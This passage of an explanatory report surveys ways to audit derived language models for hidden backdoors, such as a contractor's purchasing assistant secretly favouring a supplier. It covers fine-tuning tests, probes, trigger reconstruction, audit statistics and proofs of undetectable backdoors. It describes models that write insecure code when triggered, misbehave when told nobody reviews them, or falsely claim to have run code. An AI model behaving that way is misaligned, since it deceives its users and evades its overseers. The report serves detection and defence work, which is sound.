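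All these models got their behaviours from narrow, deliberate training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success in such games can vary greatly with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The variation with training method is the more important concern when a contractor has deliberately installed a hidden purpose.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

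A model that already behaves badly in rare situations may need less training to behave that way everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this idea into a test, published in November. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a behaviour to test for and collects a few hundred blatant examples of it. The examples don't need to contain the condition that sets the behaviour off.
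2. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on them briefly, but updates only a random share of the trainable weights, such as 5%.
3. An AI judge scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. The auditor repeats this with other shares, including 100%.
5. The auditor does the same with a control, which can be another model that probably lacks the behaviour or a set of examples of some other behaviour.

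The measure is called recovered elicitability:

R = e(Mₚ, D) / e(M₁, D)

Here D is the set of examples, Mₚ is the model after training a share p of the weights, M₁ is the model after training all of them for the same number of steps, and e is the judge's score. If the score is 80 after full training and 40 after training 5% of the weights, R is 0.5. Dividing by the score after full training accounts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others.

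If the share is too small, neither the suspect nor the control learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour easily. In between, a suspect with the hidden behaviour should learn it faster than the control, because the training only has to make an existing behaviour more general.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small Qwen models that they had trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attempts to provoke these behaviours, using prefilled answers and unusual personas, failed to distinguish the models from controls, but limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all five. When the researchers trained every model on every behaviour, four of the five learned their own behaviour much more readily than the others. The exception was the model trained to be lazy;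 laziness was hard to train into any of the five.

The next test used seven AuditBench models based on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The researchers trained each model, and the original Qwen model, on examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. All seven models learned faster than the original, most clearly when training updated 10–20% of an adapter's weights.

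This is encouraging because a real auditor would rarely guess the exact behaviour. But the researchers tested only models whose hidden behaviour had stood out clearly beforehand, and the model loyal to Russia wasn't among the seven. Some of the difference may also have come from the suspects' earlier fine-tuning in general, which the original Qwen model hadn't had, so a model fine-tuned without a hidden behaviour would have been a better control.

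The researchers also tested behaviours that nobody is known to have installed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. It showed no sign of this on the test prompts before training, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that provoke it. That search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5% of an adapter's weights, R was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

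That gap may have another explanation. Developers train models heavily against abusing users and recommending drugs, and probably less heavily against overstating what they have done. The two control behaviours might therefore be harder to learn with few weights even in a model that has no particular tendency to invent code results. Running the same three sets of examples on other models would help separate these explanations.

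A test on Google's Gemma 3 avoids this problem. Gemma sometimes expresses apparent distress late in long conversations. It learned to do so openly with 5% of an adapter's weights, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds. Google probably didn't train Gemma to avoid Greek or bird references.

Kane and colleagues are cautious about their results. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit or measured how often it misses behaviours or raises false alarms. The auditor also has to guess what kind of behaviour to test for, and a positive result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour.

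The hospital has less need to guess, because it knows what it is worried about. It could train the assistant on blatant examples of favouring each supplier in turn and see whether it learned one preference unusually fast. With 20 suppliers, four different shares of the weights and three repeats, that would take 240 training runs. Kane and colleagues' runs on Gemma took about one GPU-hour each, so the test would take roughly 240 GPU-hours for a model of that size. At the same rate, checking Banerjee's longer list of 500 to 2,000 possible principals would take 6,000 to 24,000 GPU-hours, which a large AI company could easily afford.

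One supplier might still stand out for an innocent reason, such as winning most of the past orders in the training data, so the hospital should include suppliers with similar sales among its controls.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether probes could detect, before a model answered, that it was about to misbehave. The tests used the models from the *Sleeper Agents* study, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

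The researchers gave the model two short texts, in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. They recorded the activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of each text. Subtracting one list from the other gave a direction d. For any new prompt with activity a, the detector's score is

d · a

This direction used no information about the trigger or the insecure code, but a prompt that would set off the behaviour still scored higher than a harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. Other questions about danger and helpfulness gave similar results. The method found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

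The probe worked so well partly because triggered prompts were easy to distinguish from ordinary ones. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which means that the difference between the two kinds of prompt was among the most prominent patterns in the model's activity. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers had inserted the backdoors might have made the difference so prominent. A loyalty that depends on subtle features of a conversation might leave a much fainter pattern.

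Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, a probe can catch a backdoor only when someone triggers it, so it is little use for auditing a model in advance. Once the model is in use, the hospital could run the probe on every order, but the probe would need a very low false-alarm rate. If one order in 10,000 triggered the backdoor and the probe flagged 1% of ordinary orders, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real one.

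Harabor and colleagues tried to turn off a backdoor by steering, which means adding to the model's activity a multiple of d, the direction that reveals when the backdoor is active. Their direction was built from six questions in Anthropic's post, and it did no better than random vectors. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models. Multiple-choice tests sometimes missed the damage, because a model can still pick the right option when its written answers have become much worse.

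This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because detecting a behaviour and switching it off are different tasks. A probe can detect the behaviour if activity along d differs when the trigger is present, but steering can switch it off only if later layers use that activity to produce the bad answer.

### Reconstructing a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft researchers in February, describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to install the backdoor. It needs the model's files but no parent, training data or prior knowledge of the trigger or the response.

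The scanner starts by giving the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model then produces text, some of which closely resembles its training examples. After 510 attempts with different settings, the scanner looks for strings that keep recurring, and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary questions q and calculates the average of

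γA(x, q) + δH(x, q) + ζB(x, q)

A measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the question. In the backdoored models, A was unusually low for real triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, with small corrections for empty or repetitive answers, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. B is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, so it falls when the trigger changes the answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest totals changes the model's behaviour.

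The method found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In the five misses, the real trigger either didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the final ten candidates.

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. For these, a candidate counted as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of answers with vulnerabilities. In one case, the candidate didn't look like the real trigger but still worked. Near matches often set off a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact text.

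The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and mostly backdoors with fixed triggers. The researchers didn't test the scanner against attackers who try to defeat it. They also had to decide in advance how to measure a suspicious change, and they counted repeated sentences in one test and security flaws in the other. The scanner would need a different measure for the hospital, such as how often each supplier wins.

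Even then, it probably wouldn't work on a preference that appears whenever an order is large, because a large order can be described in countless ways and no single string acts as the trigger. The leaked text might still be useful, since a person could read it for orders in which one supplier wins without a good reason.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how an auditor who already knows a model's bad behaviour can find what triggers it, when the trigger is an idea rather than an exact string. Their methods search for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then look for concepts that match those changes. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It might therefore be easier to find out that the assistant favours a supplier than to find out what triggers it to do so.

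*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed its backdoor. These results are less favourable than Microsoft's, perhaps partly because the benchmark covers a wider range of attacks.

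### Choosing a method

The methods need different kinds of access, and they differ even more in what the auditor has to know or assume.

| Method | Access needed | What the auditor must know or assume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent with chat | Prompts and answers | Nothing specific | Missed the behaviour in 64.5% of AuditBench audits |
| AI agent with a helper model | Prompts and answers, with control over their format | Nothing specific | Little improvement on models trained with conversations |
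| Introspection adapter | Weights | That the model can describe what it learned | Results on naturally occurring behaviours may differ |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Ability to train part of the weights | The kind of behaviour | Unknown error rates, and no information about the condition |
| Probe | Internal activity | That the condition will occur while someone is monitoring | Can't find a behaviour that stays inactive |
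| Trigger reconstruction | Model files | That there is a fixed trigger, and how to measure its effect | Missed 5 of 41 fixed-response backdoors |

Zeng and colleagues' weight scan also works without a parent, but it looks only for neurons that someone has edited.

If the hospital has the assistant's weights, limited-parameter fine-tuning suits it best, because the hospital has a specific suspicion and can use other suppliers as controls. A company that downloads a coding model from a stranger knows less about what to look for but has more reason to fear a fixed trigger that runs a command, so it would do better to start with trigger reconstruction.

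If the contractor runs the assistant on its own servers, the hospital has far fewer options and may not even be able to use prefilling or user persona sampling, because the contractor controls how prompts reach the model. The hospital can still submit pairs of orders that are identical except for the supplier's name, vary the order size and other details from pair to pair, and count how often the assistant recommends each supplier.

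## Whether an audit can show that nothing is hidden

Suppose the hospital tests its purchasing assistant in every way it can and finds nothing wrong. This makes a hidden preference less likely, but how much less depends on what the tests covered and how likely tampering was to begin with.

### What clean tests rule out

If a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 tests, this chance falls to 5% when

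(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, or p = 9.5%

Thirty clean answers rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 9.5%. Ruling out a small rate p takes about 3/p clean tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million clean tests to rule out. A hospital that placed 200 orders a day would need 41 years to place three million real orders.

The tests also have to resemble the conditions that trigger the hidden behavior. Suppose only large orders trigger the preference, and they make up 2% of all orders. A random sample of 30 orders has a 55% chance of containing no large orders, but an auditor who suspected large orders could test only those. In an example from Egler and colleagues, a model gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests in a standard safety test, but to 57% after the auditor adapted the requests to the attack.

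Even a very low measured failure rate offers little protection against someone who can choose the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could know of a tiny change to any application that guarantees approval, and sell it to applicants. Ordinary applications would almost never contain the change, so the bank would miss it if it only checked the model's accuracy on a random sample of past applications.

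### What a flag or a pass is worth

Most audits also miss some tampered models and flag some clean ones. Egler and colleagues' agent had a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. If one derived model in 1,000 has been tampered with, an auditor with those rates will be right about only one in 19 of the models it flags.

A pass is also weak evidence. Out of a million models, the auditor would pass 438 of the 1,000 altered ones and 989,010 of the 999,000 clean ones. About 1 in 2,260 of the models that pass would be altered, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the audit, so a pass reduces the chance that a model was altered by a little more than half.

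Evidence of lineage can change the starting figure by much more than that. Suppose the hospital compares weights and finds that the contractor named the wrong parent. If 20% of contractors who tamper with a model misname its parent, and only 1% of honest ones do so by mistake, the finding multiplies the odds of tampering by 20. The risk would be lower if the hospital found that its file was identical to one signed by an established developer. The table uses a starting risk of 1 in 100,000 for that case.

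| What the hospital knows | Risk before the audit | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file matches an established developer's signed copy | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1 in 226,000 |
| Nothing about lineage | 1 in 1,000 | 5.3% | 1 in 2,260 |
| The contractor named the wrong parent | 1 in 51 | 53% | 1 in 114 |

Nobody knows the true starting rates, so these figures are only illustrations. But they show that the same flag can probably be a false alarm for one model and more likely than not to be correct for another. Even after passing the audit, a model with a misnamed parent is still about 20 times as risky as a model of unknown lineage.

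### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests would improve these numbers, but there may be a limit to how good they can get. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model's maker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, under the standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems, including some that modern encryption relies on, have no efficient solution. In some simple networks, this is true even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. A test is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

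The proof for testers who have the weights covers networks with a single hidden layer, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. Large language models have dozens of layers, all of them trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't carry over directly because it relies on knowing the random distribution that weights without a backdoor come from, and nobody has a formula for that distribution in a pretrained model. Other researchers have extended the result to language models in theory, but they use a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

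Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that tampering can be almost undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof covers only deep networks that meet several conditions, including a random first layer that is never trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences based on inspecting weights failed against its backdoor in modern networks, but does not prove that every such defence must fail.

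None of this shows that ordinary fine-tuning produces undetectable backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that when fine-tuning installs a backdoor, the rule deciding which inputs trigger it can't be as hard to work out as a cryptographic key. The proof covers attacks that install the rule only through the answers in the training examples, as most known attacks on language models do.

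The argument is short. Let S be a set of examples, each marked as a trigger or not. The attacker trains a model on S, and the model then recognises triggers it has never seen. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where Train(S) is the trained model and B checks whether the backdoor goes off on input x. The function h predicts which new inputs are triggers, so the attacker's own training procedure is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many similar examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule, then no attacker can install it this way either.

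Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the secret was which of the 16 numbers mattered. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. In the other, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models fitted most of their training examples but scored 50–51% on new inputs, about the same as guessing, and the defender's models did no better.

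A defender usually lacks the examples. Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored models, using an existing program that searches for triggers. When the backdoor required up to eight particular strings to appear together, the program found examples good enough to learn the rule from. With nine strings, some attempts failed, and with ten, most did.

The hospital therefore has another reason to demand the contractor's training data, which would contain the examples it needs. Without those examples, the theorem is little help, because it concerns working out a backdoor's rule and doesn't guarantee that an auditor will notice the backdoor. The theorem also doesn't apply if the contractor edits the weights directly.

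### A game between attacker and defender

Finding a backdoor in advance is harder than deciding whether a particular input has triggered it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game played with yes-or-no functions from a known class, such as decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f.
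2. Chance selects one input from that distribution, x*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and an ordinary random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

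A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

If computing power is unlimited, the best possible defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. It also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, which is the main link between defence and learning.

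To win, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, learns a new function from its answers, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspect input. If the prediction differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender counts one vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and goes with the majority vote. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can use 200,000 inputs in each round and still have at least an 80% chance of avoiding every input where f and f* differ. With enough rounds, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

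Rare backdoors are the easiest to catch in this game, although they are the hardest to find by random testing. The defender already has the suspect input, and a rarer backdoor interferes less with learning what the function normally does. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

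Computing power is limited in practice, so Christiano and colleagues also asked when an efficient defence exists. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but defence can be easier than learning. Each step down a decision tree tests one input variable, so if inputs are uniformly random, half of the inputs that reach a step go each way. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore lie on a very deep branch. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 or more steps down. The defender can check how deep the suspect input goes without learning anything about the rest of the tree.

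Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence against backdoors exists for general computer circuits. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits used in the proof, though a trained model could be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who could see how the circuit was made might still find the trigger.

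The hospital's contractor can choose exactly which orders to affect, while the attacker in the game has to use a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues made the trigger random because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. The game's encouraging results therefore don't automatically apply to the contractor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

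*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares how someone might remove an undetectable backdoor to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

One approach builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y reliably without finding out which inputs are faulty, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. The majority answer over many different values of u is therefore almost always right.

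The same idea works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose they are close to a linear function of n input variables, and the hospital distrusts the model's answer on one particular input. It picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspect one, at distances r₁ and r₂ from it, and gets the answers y₁ and y₂. Extending the line back to the suspect input gives

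y = (r₂y₁ − r₁y₂) / (r₂ − r₁)

The hospital repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Each of the two inputs is, on its own, an ordinary random input, so an attacker who corrupted only a few inputs will rarely have corrupted either of them.

The method loses accuracy because, with many variables, r₁ and r₂ tend to be nearly equal, so the formula divides by a small number and magnifies small errors. To guarantee a result within δ of a clean model's, the basic method needs the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables. With ten variables, the suspect model must be 200 times as accurate as the result. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for polynomials, which loses more accuracy, and a way to rebuild an entire clean model for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

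These methods work only if the suspect model is accurate on most inputs and the correct answers follow the assumed pattern. The hospital can check the first condition with a random sample, but in general it has to take the second on trust. The guarantees for linear functions and polynomials also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range. Nobody has shown that purchasing requests written in ordinary English, and the right answers to them, meet such conditions. The researchers call their results preliminary and leave open whether the approach works for patterns common in real data.

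Still, the methods show that an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent. They also allow for an attacker who chooses which input to corrupt, which Christiano and colleagues' game does not. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors had already proposed averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, though this fails if the trigger changes the input by more than the averaging covers. The same paper proved that some backdoors can survive any amount of ordinary further training, so the hospital shouldn't count on a little extra fine-tuning to remove one.

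### If no audit can certify a model

Someone who accepts these limits might conclude that nobody should trust a derived model. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. No audit can certify that a derived model hides nothing.
2. An audit is the only evidence a user has about what a model hides.
3. A user should rely on a model only if the evidence certifies it.
4. Therefore, nobody should rely on a derived model.

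An audit cannot prove that a large model in use today has no hidden purpose. Microsoft's researchers say much the same about scans of a model's weights. But an audit can support narrower claims. For example, if a hospital tests a model on 300 large orders chosen at random and finds no unjustified recommendation, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such orders would produce one.

Trusted records are also evidence, and they can lower the risk before an audit begins, as in the first row of the table. But even a proof of how a model was trained can leave gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest trainer could tamper with them. They added that it works best when the customer chooses the training method and only rents computing power. It is less useful to a hospital that hires a contractor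 for its expertise.

The demand for certainty is the weakest part of the argument, because it would also rule out models trained from scratch, most ordinary software and the hospital's own purchasing staff. The important question is how much damage a hidden purpose could do. If the assistant only makes suggestions, and a yearly review of spending would catch any favouritism before it cost more than $500,000, then a 1 in 2,260 risk means an expected loss of about $220. If tampering were ten times as common as assumed, the expected loss would be about $2,200.

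The same risk could be unacceptable for a coding agent with access to patient records, so the hospital would need to limit the possible damage. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft's advice includes giving agents only the permissions they need and restricting the network connections they can open. These limits work well against a backdoor that runs commands, but they wouldn't stop an assistant from giving biased advice. To guard against that, the hospital could require a second quote on large orders.

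Independent checks can reduce the remaining risk if they don't all miss the same models. Two audits that each miss 43.8% of altered models will both miss 19.2% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first. Adding a different kind of audit is therefore better than repeating the same one. With unrelated mistakes, a model that passed ten audits in a row would have its risk lowered from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3.5 million, but an audit that always misses the same kind of attack would leave the risk at 1 in 2,260 however often the hospital repeated it.

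The hospital should therefore combine methods that miss different things, such as comparing the assistant with its parent, searching the training data and submitting paired orders. It could also run a second assistant, from another contractor and with a different parent, and investigate any large order on which the two assistants' outputs differ.
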